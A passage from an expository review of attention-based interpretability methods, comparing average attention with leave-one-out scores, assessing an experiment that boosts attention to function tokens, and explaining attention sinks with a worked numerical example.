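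This comparison is between attention in one model and leave-one-out scores in another, but it also limits how well the two could agree within a single model. If average attention has an r² of 0.904 between two open models, and the first model's attention has an r² of 0.005 with the second model's leave-one-out scores, then the second model's attention can have an r² of at most about 0.14 with its own leave-one-out scores. This limit is only a guide, because it combines medians over different pairs, but it rules out strong agreement in a typical case.

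Much of the failure arises because leave-one-out scores can be positive or negative, while attention weights have no sign. When Chlenski and colleagues compared average attention in an open model with the absolute values of another model's leave-one-out scores, r² was 0.20. Part of this agreement came from the question, which receives the most attention and has the largest effect when deleted. Among passage sentences alone, r² was 0.14, or 0.11 after allowing for sentence length. For rollout, it was only 0.02. Average attention and rollout were also almost unrelated to each other, so two researchers who both report "attention" may be measuring very different things.

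These results look much worse for attention than those for AT2, but the tasks differ, which may explain the gap. When a model copies a fact from a document into its response, a sentence that receives attention from the right heads will usually make the response more likely, so it does little harm that attention weights have no sign. In a yes-or-no question, evidence for both answers may attract attention. Chlenski and colleagues also tested only fixed ways of combining heads, so it is unknown whether learned coefficients would work on BoolQ. The evidence for learned combinations comes from question answering, summarisation and attributing a response to the model's earlier thoughts.

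Sentence ablation can miss the reason for a "false" answer in BoolQ. A "true" answer usually depends on one sentence that states the fact, but a "false" answer may depend on the passage never mentioning something, and deleting sentences cannot test for that. The experiments reflect this difference. In the third of prompts where a Qwen model's answer depended most on one sentence, the same sentence was most important to both Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other prompts. Qwen answered "true" to most of the prompts in that third. Among those it answered "false", its agreement with various commercial models was 53% to 68%.

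Leave-one-out requires only the probabilities of a few output tokens, but even these are unavailable for some commercial models. Chlenski and colleagues had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 models for this reason, so they have no direct results for the newest systems.

### Increasing attention to chosen tokens

Researchers can also alter attention directly and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) did this with articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they call function tokens. They had found that average attention falls steeply with distance, and suspected that function tokens help models carry information across a sentence. To test this, they added a constant δ to the attention scores of all function tokens before the softmax, in every head and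 layer.

With δ = 2, the average attention weight on function tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These are relative increases of 16% and 24%, although the phrase "attention mass" might suggest that 16% to 24% of all attention moved to these tokens.

The change did not significantly improve GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B after correction for multiple tests. It improved OPT-1.3B by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but made it slightly worse at 40 to 90. LLaMA-3.2-3B got up to 5 points worse, but that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention largely describes the model's computation without controlling it.

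The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that increasing attention to all function tokens at once is a poor way to improve these models. It does not show that the original weights had no effect. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, while some of the important null results concern distances of 40 to 90. Because they altered every layer, they also changed the vectors that later layers attend to, which makes their results harder to interpret than those of Serrano and Smith's weight erasure.

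A second experiment tested whether models whose attention declines faster with distance are worse at recalling a fact among three distractors. The table shows how much attention declines between a distance of 5 tokens and 80, and the share of trials in which the model ranked the right name above all three distractors.

| | Decline in attention | Right name ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 10.0% |
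| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 90% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84.0% |

Dangal and Shakya write that the difference between LLaMA and OPT is the opposite of what the decline in attention would predict. Their figures contradict this, because the model that keeps the most attention at a distance also recalls the most. Comparing three models that differ in size and design can't establish a causal link between attention and recall, but these results give no reason to reject one.

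Their argument about commas is more interesting. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007 at a distance of 80 tokens, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. In their view, a new comma helps because the model computes a new vector at that position, whereas extra attention to an existing comma only increases the influence of a vector the model already has. However, the content words were inserted at random positions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the comma from the effect of its position.

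### Attention sinks

Many language models put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens, regardless of what those tokens mean. Dangal and Shakya credit Xiao and colleagues with identifying this pattern, called an *attention sink*, and also observed it themselves. At a distance of exactly 100 tokens, their sampling sometimes selected the start of the text. Average attention had fallen by more than 80% at slightly shorter distances, but at 100 tokens it was 3.7 times as high as at a distance of 5 in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 2.6 times as high in OPT-1.3B. They excluded the 100-token distance from the analysis.

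Two kinds of erasure can give opposite results for an attention sink, a token that receives a large weight but contributes little to the output. Value zeroing leaves the other tokens' attention weights unchanged, while removing the sink from the softmax rescales them, as in Serrano and Smith's weight erasure. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.90, "dull" 0.08 and "film" 0.02, and their contributions towards "negative" before weighting are 0, 3 and 1. The head's weighted total is 0.26. Zeroing the first token's value leaves that total unchanged, but removing the token from the softmax raises the other weights to 0.8 and 0.2 and the total to 2.6.

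| | First token | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Push | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Change after zeroing the value | 0 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| Change after removal from the softmax | +2.34 | −0.24 | −0.015 |

Zeroing the first token's value makes that token the least important of the three. Removing the token from the softmax makes it by far the most important, because the weights on "dull" and "film" become ten times as large. The ranking by attention exactly matches the ranking from removal and contradicts the one from zeroing.

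Both results are correct, but they describe different changes. The first token adds no content, but it keeps the head's output small by absorbing attention. Rescaling had little effect on decisions in Serrano and Smith's classifiers, but it can matter more in a transformer, because the residual connection adds the head's output to a vector that is not rescaled. A real sink's contribution need not be exactly zero, but the two results will differ whenever a heavily weighted token has a very short value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues found this combination in BERT's separator token.

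A third kind of erasure is to delete the first token from the text. If the sink depends on position and not on the word, the next token can become the sink, and the head's output may hardly change.

Methods for finding the context behind a response mostly avoid this problem because the start of the prompt is usually not one of the sources they erase. This is true even of AT2, whose training ablations block attention to the erased tokens and so rescale the remaining weights. Sinks can still distort average attention. A head that puts 95% of its attention on the first token has at most 5% left for the context, so it contributes little to the average even if that 5% determines which fact the model copies. A learned coefficient can give such a head more influence.
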